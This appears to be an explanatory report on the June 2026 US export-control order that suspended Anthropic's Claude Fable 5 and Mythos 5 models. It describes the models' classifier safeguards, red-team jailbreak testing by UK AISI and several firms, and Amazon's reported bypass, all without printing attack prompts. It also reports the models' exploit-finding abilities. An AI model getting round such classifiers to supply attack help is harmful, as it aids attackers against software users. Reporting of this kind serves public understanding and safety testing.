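# The US export control order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

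## Fable 5 and the rules on AI releases before 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models without a licence. The models were Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the general public three days earlier, and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version for vetted security teams. Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. The department had acted under export control law, which mostly covers goods and technical know-how leaving the country. Ten days before its order, President Trump had signed an executive order under which government review of new AI models would be voluntary.

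### Why Anthropic held Mythos-class models back

Anthropic sorts its models into tiers by capability. Opus was the highest tier until April 2026, when Anthropic introduced the Mythos class above it. Anthropic announced the first Mythos-class model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April, but released it only to selected organisations because it could be used to attack other people's software.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws unknown to the software's developers) within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing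 tools had run five million times without catching it. The model also chained together several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to get from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this without human steering.

A newly found software flaw can help both defenders and attackers, so Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They used Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code for flaws and to simulate attacks on their own systems. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

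In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic counted more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity and wrote that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. On 2 June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. The programme therefore publicly included foreign access to Mythos-class models before the Commerce Department acted. Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government, among others.

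In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level capabilities to everyone would take highly robust safeguards that it, and to its knowledge every other developer, had "yet to develop". But one week later it released Fable 5 and described the safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic is very unlikely to have built them in that week, since by 5 June outsiders had already made some 100,000 attempts to break a very similar set. More likely, the 2 June wording was cautious or already out of date.

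### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but different safeguards. Anthropic's launch post of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), sets out the terms of release. Fable 5 went to the general public that day. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and a small number of biology researchers were to get a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted instead. Both models cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model available to the public, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

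The two models differ mainly in safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the models, describes the two stages of the cybersecurity classifier. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers passing through it as it processes text). Anything the probe flags goes to a separate language model, which uses the probe's result in deciding whether to block the conversation. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers, and work on building frontier AI systems.

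In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason unless they have arranged a fallback. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, so they also stop a wide margin of requests that are probably harmless. It reported that the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began storing all traffic from Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that staff could look for new attacks.

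Anthropic measured the underlying model's hacking skill with the safeguards off:

| Test | What counts as success | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing a known flaw from a short description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Finding an unknown flaw and gaining at least the power to write to memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench | Share of steps completed towards a full attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 69% | 40% |
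| Firefox 147 | A full working exploit, starting from known crashes | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

Opus 4.8, which anyone could already use, was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws but far worse at turning a flaw into a working attack. The Firefox test somewhat overstates the abilities of all three models because it leaves out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, but the gap between them is too large for that to matter much.

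The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing AI models, ran its own tests on early versions of Mythos 5. In one simulated company network, the model completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. No model tested, including Mythos 5, finished a second simulation that added basic defences. Mythos 5 also made little progress against a simulated industrial control system. The institute judged it capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it was inside. The simulations had no human defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-run network.

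Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, after 27 turns on average. Anthropic concluded that with the classifiers on, Fable 5 gave a hacker no more help than Opus 4.8 would. That conclusion holds only as long as people cannot get past the classifiers.

### What testers found before launch

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, such as help with a particular task, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviours. Universal jailbreaks are far more useful to attackers, who don't have to start again for each behaviour they want.

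UK AISI got furthest in breaking the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that produced single answers about finding and exploiting flaws. After roughly two more days, they had extended the method to longer tasks, in which the model uses software tools over many steps, and sometimes got several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get a complete attack. The institute described these as interim results from a compressed testing window, and it was still working on the method when Fable 5 was released.

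Other testers had less success, though many of them were attacking a stand-in, Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public contest with prizes for breaking the stand-in. About 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated took around 1,000 hours, produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Contestants could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block, and a serious attacker would want to do both. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, got the stand-in to exploit a Firefox vulnerability, and needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version of the safeguards. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of its test tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8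 under its ordinary safeguards.

The US government's role in this period is harder to establish. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on 12 June, Anthropic said it had worked with the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams to attack Fable 5's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" in the weeks before launch. The system card's chapter on cybersecurity describes the work of UK AISI and several firms in some detail but names no US agency, though one outside partner is anonymous. The claim that American officials took part therefore rests on a statement Anthropic wrote while contesting the government's order. The claim is still plausible, because Anthropic had been doing pre-release testing with US agencies for nearly two years, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It is not known how many of the hours were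 American or what the testers reported back.

Anthropic wrote in the launch post that it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. It also disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. In the system card, Anthropic said it expected the classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack" by top experts. Anyone who read these documents on 9 June had fair warning that someone would report a jailbreak. But nobody had settled how bad a jailbreak would have to be before the government stepped in, or which part of the government would do so.

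### Export control in brief

Governments use export controls to restrict the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries, usually for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Most American exports don't need a licence, which is official permission for a particular transfer. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

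The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, regulates exports of civilian technology, including items that also have military uses. BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under that act.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, at *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, "export" includes sending an item out of the United States in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is known as a deemed export. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. If an American chip company shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer in its Texas office, the law treats that as an export to India, and the company needs whatever licence it would have needed to send the designs there. BIS's *Deemed Exports*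 lists universities, research institutions and biochemical firms among the main users of such licences.

Under the EAR, an individual is a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, notes that people often use "foreign national" to mean the same thing. A colleague on a temporary work visa is therefore a foreign person, but a green-card holder is not.

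### Washington and AI models before the launch

The Biden administration issued an export rule that covered AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, and companies were to comply from 15 May. The rule dealt largely with advanced chips, but it also created a control on model weights, classified as 4E091, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The control applied to certain advanced closed-weight models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights.

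The AI Diffusion Rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration's BIS began to repeal it and told enforcement staff not to enforce it. BIS said that a formal notice and a replacement rule would follow, but not when the replacement would come or what it would contain, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. AI companies lost the only published text specifying which models' weights would need an export licence.

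The remaining arrangements were voluntary. Several companies gave their strongest models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) observed that CAISI's staff did not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced hacking expertise found elsewhere in the government.

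Anthropic's standing in Washington was mixed. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. The dispute was over terms of use, because the Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It did not involve hacking ability or foreign users. Yet within about two months Anthropic was working with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the Office of the National Cyber Director and others on how the government should handle models like Mythos.

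The White House had meanwhile blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos Preview, according to press reports that Kahn cited in late May. No published rule contained such a restriction, and Kahn called the arrangement "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for one model. OpenAI did not face the same scrutiny when it widened access to GPT-5.5, although that model scored close to Mythos in tests of hacking skill. The 2 June expansion of Glasswing suggests that the White House had at least partly relented by then.

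An attempt to set up a more regular process nearly failed. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May that would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already on their way. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of" the order and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traced the reversal to a call that morning from David Sacks, the president's former adviser on AI, who had reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build AI models, also lobbied Trump.

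The two law professors thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be, though they conceded that a 90-day wait was a real drawback and that CAISI might lack the staff for the work. They worried more about having no settled procedure. On 26 May they wrote that, without one, a White House under immense pressure would have to improvise when a dangerous model arrived, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

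A week later Trump signed the order after all. The text was almost the same, but Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the 90 days had become 30. The signed version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about strengthening the government's own cyber defences and setting up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and patching software flaws. Its third section deals with new AI models.

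In that section Trump gave the Treasury Secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", with the director of the NSA deciding which models qualify. In the same 60 days, they were to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company could ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The release to partners could come well before any public launch. The Commerce Department, which had wanted to keep its lead on testing models, got only a consulting role, through its standards institute.

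The agencies had until 1 August to produce the benchmarks and the framework. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, a week after the signing, developers still had no finished procedure to follow. Any testing that Anthropic did with the government before the launch came under older, voluntary arrangements. These included formal agreements that the Commerce Department had signed with leading AI developers to test their models through CAISI before release, as Frazier and Rozenshtein noted.

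Critics disagreed about how voluntary the new framework would be. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected such open-ended orders to give officials more ways to control AI. One clause guards against the outcome Thierer expected by stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing new models. The clause keeps officials from reading a new licensing power into the section, but it does not cover powers they already had. A standard provision at the end of the order preserves the authority Congress has granted to each department, which for Commerce included export control under ECRA.

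## Amazon's warning and the ultimatum of 11 and 12 June

The day before the Commerce Department acted, Amazon warned the administration that its researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. The only on-the-record sources are Anthropic's statement, a social media post by David Sacks, a brief comment from Amazon and the department's letter, which several news organisations saw. Almost everything else comes from unnamed people, most of them close to one side of the dispute.

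### How the warning reached the government

Within two days of Fable 5's release on Tuesday 9 June, Amazon researchers testing the model had found prompts that got it to give out restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune reconstruction that drew on more than half a dozen people involved. Security experts soon disputed whether the finding was dangerous.

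Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, already had a call with White House officials scheduled for Thursday 11 June on another subject. Two people familiar with Amazon told Fortune that Jassy raised the flaw on that call, that the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he spoke to Bessent the same day. Bessent had been leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because he feared what AI-driven attacks could do to the financial system. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) quotes a source who named Bessent as the first official to hear of the problem, which doesn't quite fit with the earlier White House call.

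Several news organisations reported Jassy's role, all citing unnamed sources, some of whom may be the same people. The technology news site The Information reported it first, citing two sources, according to GeekWire. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Jassy had told Bessent and other officials what the researchers had found, according to Constantin's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026). Reuters cited a single source, who said Jassy was "among tech leaders" raising concerns that week. The Straits Times published the Reuters story as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026).

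It is unclear who the other tech leaders were. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five more companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but does not name them or describe what they said. Sources also told The New York Times that several firms had spoken to the White House, and several sources considered Jassy's message the most influential. The Philadelphia Inquirer republished the Times report as *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

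It is also unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. Nolan (2026) noted in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* that Politico had quoted one person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", which is consistent with Politico's account but does not confirm it. If the government did ask, the warning came about less by chance than the story of the pre-arranged call suggests.

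### Amazon's stake in Anthropic

Amazon had a lot to lose from a shutdown. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also supplies Anthropic with computing power, sells access to Claude models through its cloud service, and was a launch partner in Project Glasswing. These ties gave the warning weight in Washington, because officials could hardly dismiss it as an attack by a rival. They also make it unlikely that Jassy was trying to get the models taken down, though he must have known how tense relations were between Anthropic and the administration. One Amazon engineer told Fortune that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". Amazon stayed out of the negotiations that followed.

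Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs. Fortune's sources for the call were close to Amazon, which had an interest in not appearing to have singled out a company it partly owns. But other reporting supports their account. Several officials told the New York Times that Amazon's written account of the flaw was misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same worrying capabilities. The blogger thezvi, in *American Government Takes Down Claude*, guessed, without inside information, that Jassy's concern was mostly a general one that got mixed up with this jailbreak.

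Explaining why the administration treated Anthropic differently, an official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government. This argument is about the underlying model's abilities and is not a response to the complaint that GPT-5.5 could also do the specific things Amazon got Fable 5 to do.

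### Friday 12 June

The accounts of Friday come from different people and do not fit together neatly. All times are Eastern.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the new model | An official, to Axios |
| 1:00 or 1:15 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, to Axios (1:00); people briefed on the talks, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (1:15) |
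| During the day | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in several calls that the bypass is narrow; Bessent tells him he is making a bad decision | Politico, as relayed by Nolan |
| Before the letter | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phones Amodei at Trump's direction and says that a letter imposing export controls is coming | A US official, to Axios |
| 5:21 p.m. | The letter arrives | Anthropic |
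| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |
| That night | Amodei calls Lutnick back, having realised that the models will have to go offline; Lutnick replies that this was the goal | A US official, to Axios |

Accounts of the 90-minute deadline come from people who worked for Anthropic, were close to the company or had heard about the talks. Anthropic left the deadline out of its public statement, but three news organisations reported it, and none of the officials they quoted disputed it. A deadline set at 1:00 or 1:15 would have run out by 2:45 at the latest, more than two and a half hours before the letter came. The officials may have kept negotiating after it passed, or the letter may not have been ready.

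Reports also differ on what the officials wanted. Herrera and Nolan described a choice between fixing the jailbreak and taking the models off the market. The sources who gave the time of the call mentioned only taking them down. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the first report of the order, quoted an official who said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to "pause releasing" the models, which had been out since Tuesday. These demands probably came to the same thing, because if the deadline was real, Anthropic could meet it only by switching the models off. It could not have built and tested a fix in 90 minutes, and the fix that officials eventually accepted took more than two weeks.

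Anthropic's source told Axios that the callers cited a "national security threat" and gave no details. According to the New York Times, Anthropic then tried to find out what the concern was, since the Commerce Department's own review and testing of Fable 5 had found nothing significant. This account, which also comes from unnamed people, gives some support to Anthropic's claim that American officials had tested the model. But Anthropic must soon have known what the concern was, because Amazon had already told it about the bypass, and Anthropic's executives were arguing with officials about that finding before the day was over.

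It is just as unclear how much the government knew by then. A US official later told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the problem needed attention, but did not say whether this was before or after the letter. Any tests before the letter would have had to be done in roughly a day. On 16 June, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told PBS that there was still little public detail about what had caused such alarm (Sy and Hudgins, *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*).

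### Did Anthropic refuse?

The fullest account of the administration's side from a named source is David Sacks's post on X on 13 June. Sacks had left his White House job but still advised the administration. His account is second-hand, based on conversations with people inside and outside the government, and he introduced it as "what I believe to be true".

According to the text that thezvi reproduced, Sacks argued that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, and that if the guardrails failed, people who shouldn't have Mythos's hacking abilities would get them. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused." He accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, against everything it had said about itself. He said the administration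 had imposed the export control reluctantly and hoped to lift it as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem. He denied any link between the control and the company's fight with the Pentagon.

Sacks did not mention a deadline or say what kind of fix would have been enough. He wrote that Anthropic had to patch any vulnerability, "big or small", because it had itself promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon. As thezvi objected, no AI company could meet that standard if it were taken literally, because every usable model has some weakness that a determined attacker can find. A demand to block one known method would have been far easier to satisfy. Sacks's post does not make clear which of these two demands Amodei turned down.

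Unnamed officials were angrier. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one said some in the administration had argued for giving Anthropic another chance and now regretted it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking described the company's opening position as "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". Another Axios source complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Senior White House officials told Politico that the export controls were a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation.

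People on Anthropic's side denied the central charge. One person briefed on Amodei's conversations told the New York Times that the company was happy to discuss the concerns, and a source close to the company told Axios that it had not refused to resolve the issue. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about the 9 June release several times and heard no objection. Anthropic itself went further and said it had received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5, but the reporting does not specify who gave that approval or in what form.

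Some officials also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the 2 June order. This is their weakest complaint, because the voluntary review process did not yet exist on 9 June and companies had very little to comply with.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Both say that Amodei or his colleagues argued the flaw was minor, and neither says that Anthropic offered to take the models down before the letter came. Anthropic repeated its argument publicly in a statement that evening. Officials were therefore right that the company played down the warning, but whether it was wrong to do so depends on how serious the flaw was. Most likely Anthropic declined to withdraw the models that afternoon but was willing to keep talking. Sacks could call that a refusal even though Anthropic's defenders could truthfully say the company had not refused to solve the problem.

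The claim that there was no earlier warning is harder to reconcile with an official's account of hours of talks early on Friday. If those talks took place before 1 p.m., the call cannot have been a complete surprise. The official may have been thinking of the afternoon, or Anthropic's side may have meant something narrower. The source who spoke to Herrera and Nolan said that the government had given no prior indication that it considered the *export* of Fable a national security threat. That is compatible with earlier conversations about the jailbreak. It also doesn't cover Mythos, over which the government had reportedly threatened export controls before.

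### Why the order covered Mythos 5

The jailbreak alone does not explain why the government restricted both models. Amazon's researchers had bypassed safeguards on Fable 5, but Mythos 5 did not have those safeguards, so its users did not need a jailbreak.

Officials may not have distinguished between Fable 5 and Mythos. The two have the same weights, and the official who first explained the order to Axios said that another company had claimed to jailbreak "Mythos". If officials worried that the underlying model was too dangerous, an order naming only Fable 5 would have looked incomplete.

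The government had a separate worry that the wrong foreigners might be using Mythos. According to the White House, the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls around the start of June, after learning that an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the case involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without any such threat.

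According to the Washington Post, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that were to get Mythos, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecom company that the administration suspected of links to China. Other news accounts suggested that this was SK Telecom, which said there was "no basis" for connecting it with China. The two numbers add up to roughly the 150 organisations in Anthropic's 2 June announcement, so this was probably the same expansion. The Post also reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The New York Times was told that NSA officials had no part in Friday's decision, but the agency could have argued for controls earlier without being involved when Lutnick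 imposed them.

The Post's version makes Amazon's phone call look less important. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* pointed out the newspaper's disclosure that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns it, which is a fair reason for caution. Still, the White House's account of an earlier threat supports the main point.

A more alarming explanation has less support. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group, how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak and the export controls.

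According to a Reuters report published as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick gave another reason in his letter, writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. That risk applies to both models and does not depend on a jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has also denied that a phone call was the basis for the order. Sacks, however, wrote only about the jailbreak and said that fixing it would end the matter. The official who spoke to Axios on the night of the order gave a third explanation, saying that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

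Foreign access is a better explanation than Amazon's finding for why the order covered Mythos 5, and it had been a concern for longer. Amazon's warning probably determined when the government acted, and gave officials who already wanted controls on Mythos an urgent reason to impose them.

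## What the directive required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's brief letter to Dario Amodei imposed a licence requirement that depended on where the models went as well as who used them. Until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, the public knew its terms only from news reports and Anthropic's summary. Anthropic had described it, nearly accurately, as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals.

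### A licence requirement sent by letter

The directive was an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes such a letter as a confidential written notice from BIS to one company that it now needs a licence to export something.

In July 2024 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described four ways it alerts companies and universities to customers who might pass goods on to restricted users, for example in Russia. Three of them ask the recipient to take extra care or voluntarily stop dealing with someone, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks* (2024). The fourth, an "is informed" letter, creates a legal duty. It normally sets out which items or activities now need a licence and how BIS will review applications, and a company that goes ahead without a licence breaks the Export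 Administration Regulations.

The item does not have to be on BIS's published control list. *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (Export Compliance Daily, 2023) reports that BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022 before it issued a public rule on 7 October restricting many chip-related exports to China. The lawyer complained that the items in these letters were missing from the control list and that BIS was not treating them equally. An industry-wide rule replaced the chip letters within weeks, whereas Commerce withdrew the Anthropic letter without issuing a rule.

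As Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a requirement imposed this way also takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment period that usually comes before a new regulation. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could therefore impose the requirement alone, but a licence application from Anthropic would also have had to get past reviewers at the State, Defense and Energy departments.

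The letter bound only Anthropic, whereas a public rule would have covered every company with a comparable model. OpenAI could therefore keep offering GPT-5.5 abroad.

The directive imposed a licence requirement, which forbids something unless the government permits it. Anthropic referred in its statement to "recalling a commercial model", but in a recall the seller takes back or repairs a defective product, and Lutnick identified no defect in his letter and asked for no repair. Other people called the directive a ban, as in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, which is more accurate for foreign users. A ban forbids something outright, so how much the licence requirement differs from one depends on how willing BIS is to grant licences.

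### The terms

The directive required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for an individually validated licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including deemed exports and deemed re-exports. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the central sentence. BIS grants this type of licence to a particular applicant for particular transactions. Axios had first described it as an additional application on top of the basic licence, but the published sentence contains only one requirement.

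The EAR defines each of the five kinds of transaction separately. Cyber Security News (2026) matches most of these definitions to the letter's terms, and CustomsMobile reproduces the regulation on deemed re-exports. The examples here are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking the model out of the United States in any manner | Anthropic copies the model from a server in Virginia to one in Ireland |
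| Re-export | Sending it from one foreign country to another | The Irish data centre sends its copy to Japan |
| In-country transfer | Passing it on within one foreign country | The Irish data centre gives its copy to another Irish company |
| Deemed export | Releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States | Anthropic gives the model's weights to a Canadian employee in San Francisco |
| Deemed re-export | Releasing it abroad to someone from a third country | The Irish data centre gives the weights to a Brazilian technician in Dublin |

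"In-country transfer" means a transfer within a foreign country. Axios rendered it as "domestic transfer", which wrongly suggests that Anthropic needed a licence to supply an American customer from within the United States.

In all five examples, somebody receives a copy of the model, whereas ordinary users of Fable 5 only send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back. The letter's central sentence does not contain the word "access". Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". But in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), lawyers at Mayer Brown interpreted the letter as treating remote use of a model as a release of that model.

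Whether the law permits Mayer Brown's reading is disputed, but the government clearly intended it. A letter that covered only copies of the weights would have let Anthropic keep its chatbot running for customers everywhere, which officials had spent that Friday trying to stop. Anthropic also acted as though the letter covered use through its apps and developer interface.

The letter named Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and no other model. Opus 4.8 remained available to everyone, including foreign users.

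To get a licence, Anthropic had to apply through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system, and cite the letter in the "additional information" field. Lutnick warned that failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the copy that Reuters saw and Dawn reported on. The early Axios report had mentioned only financial and civil penalties.

The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it. Mayer Brown reported that Lutnick first relaxed it on 26 June, when he exempted certain trusted partners from it for Mythos 5. He lifted it altogether on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick listed the same kinds of transaction in his letter that day and told the company that they no longer needed a licence.

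### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on one regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, and one section of a statute. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the regulation in January 2021, explaining at the time that it carried out an instruction from Congress, in the Export Control Reform Act, to control exports connected with foreign military intelligence services.

The general prohibition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's current *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* bars anyone from exporting an item subject to the EAR without a licence if they know it is meant for a military-intelligence end use or end user in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus the countries under the tightest American restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea.

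A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A military-intelligence end use means developing, producing, operating, maintaining or repairing certain military items intended to support such an organisation, or building something into those items.

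Lutnick used paragraph (b), which covers cases where the exporter does not know of any such use. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because there is an "unacceptable risk" that the items will end up with these users. BIS can write to the company or publish a notice or an amendment in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The paragraph applies to any item subject to the EAR, even if it is not on the control list. That was useful to Commerce because the Trump administration had repealed the only list entry written for AI model weights.

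The statutory provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA's section on new technology. According to the text on FindLaw, Congress told the president to set up a regular process in which several agencies identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The process must draw on public and classified information, consider how far other countries have developed the technologies, and include a public comment period. The Commerce Secretary must then control exports of the technologies identified.

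The Secretary can do that by publishing regulations or through interim controls. The statute gives "informing a person that a license is required for export" as an example of an interim control, which describes the kind of letter Lutnick sent. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

Lutnick may have cited both provisions because neither alone offered both speed and worldwide reach. The military-intelligence regulation lets BIS act on any item at once, but only for a short list of countries. The emerging-technology provision isn't limited to particular countries, but it applies to technologies that the government has identified through the process Congress set out. Lawyers soon questioned whether either provision could support the letter's immediate, worldwide restrictions.

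### The missing reasons

Lutnick gave no facts to support the order. Reuters reported that he cited foreign military intelligence as his reason, but this only restates the test in § 744.22(b). He did not say who might obtain the models or what they might do with them. Bloomberg found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary.

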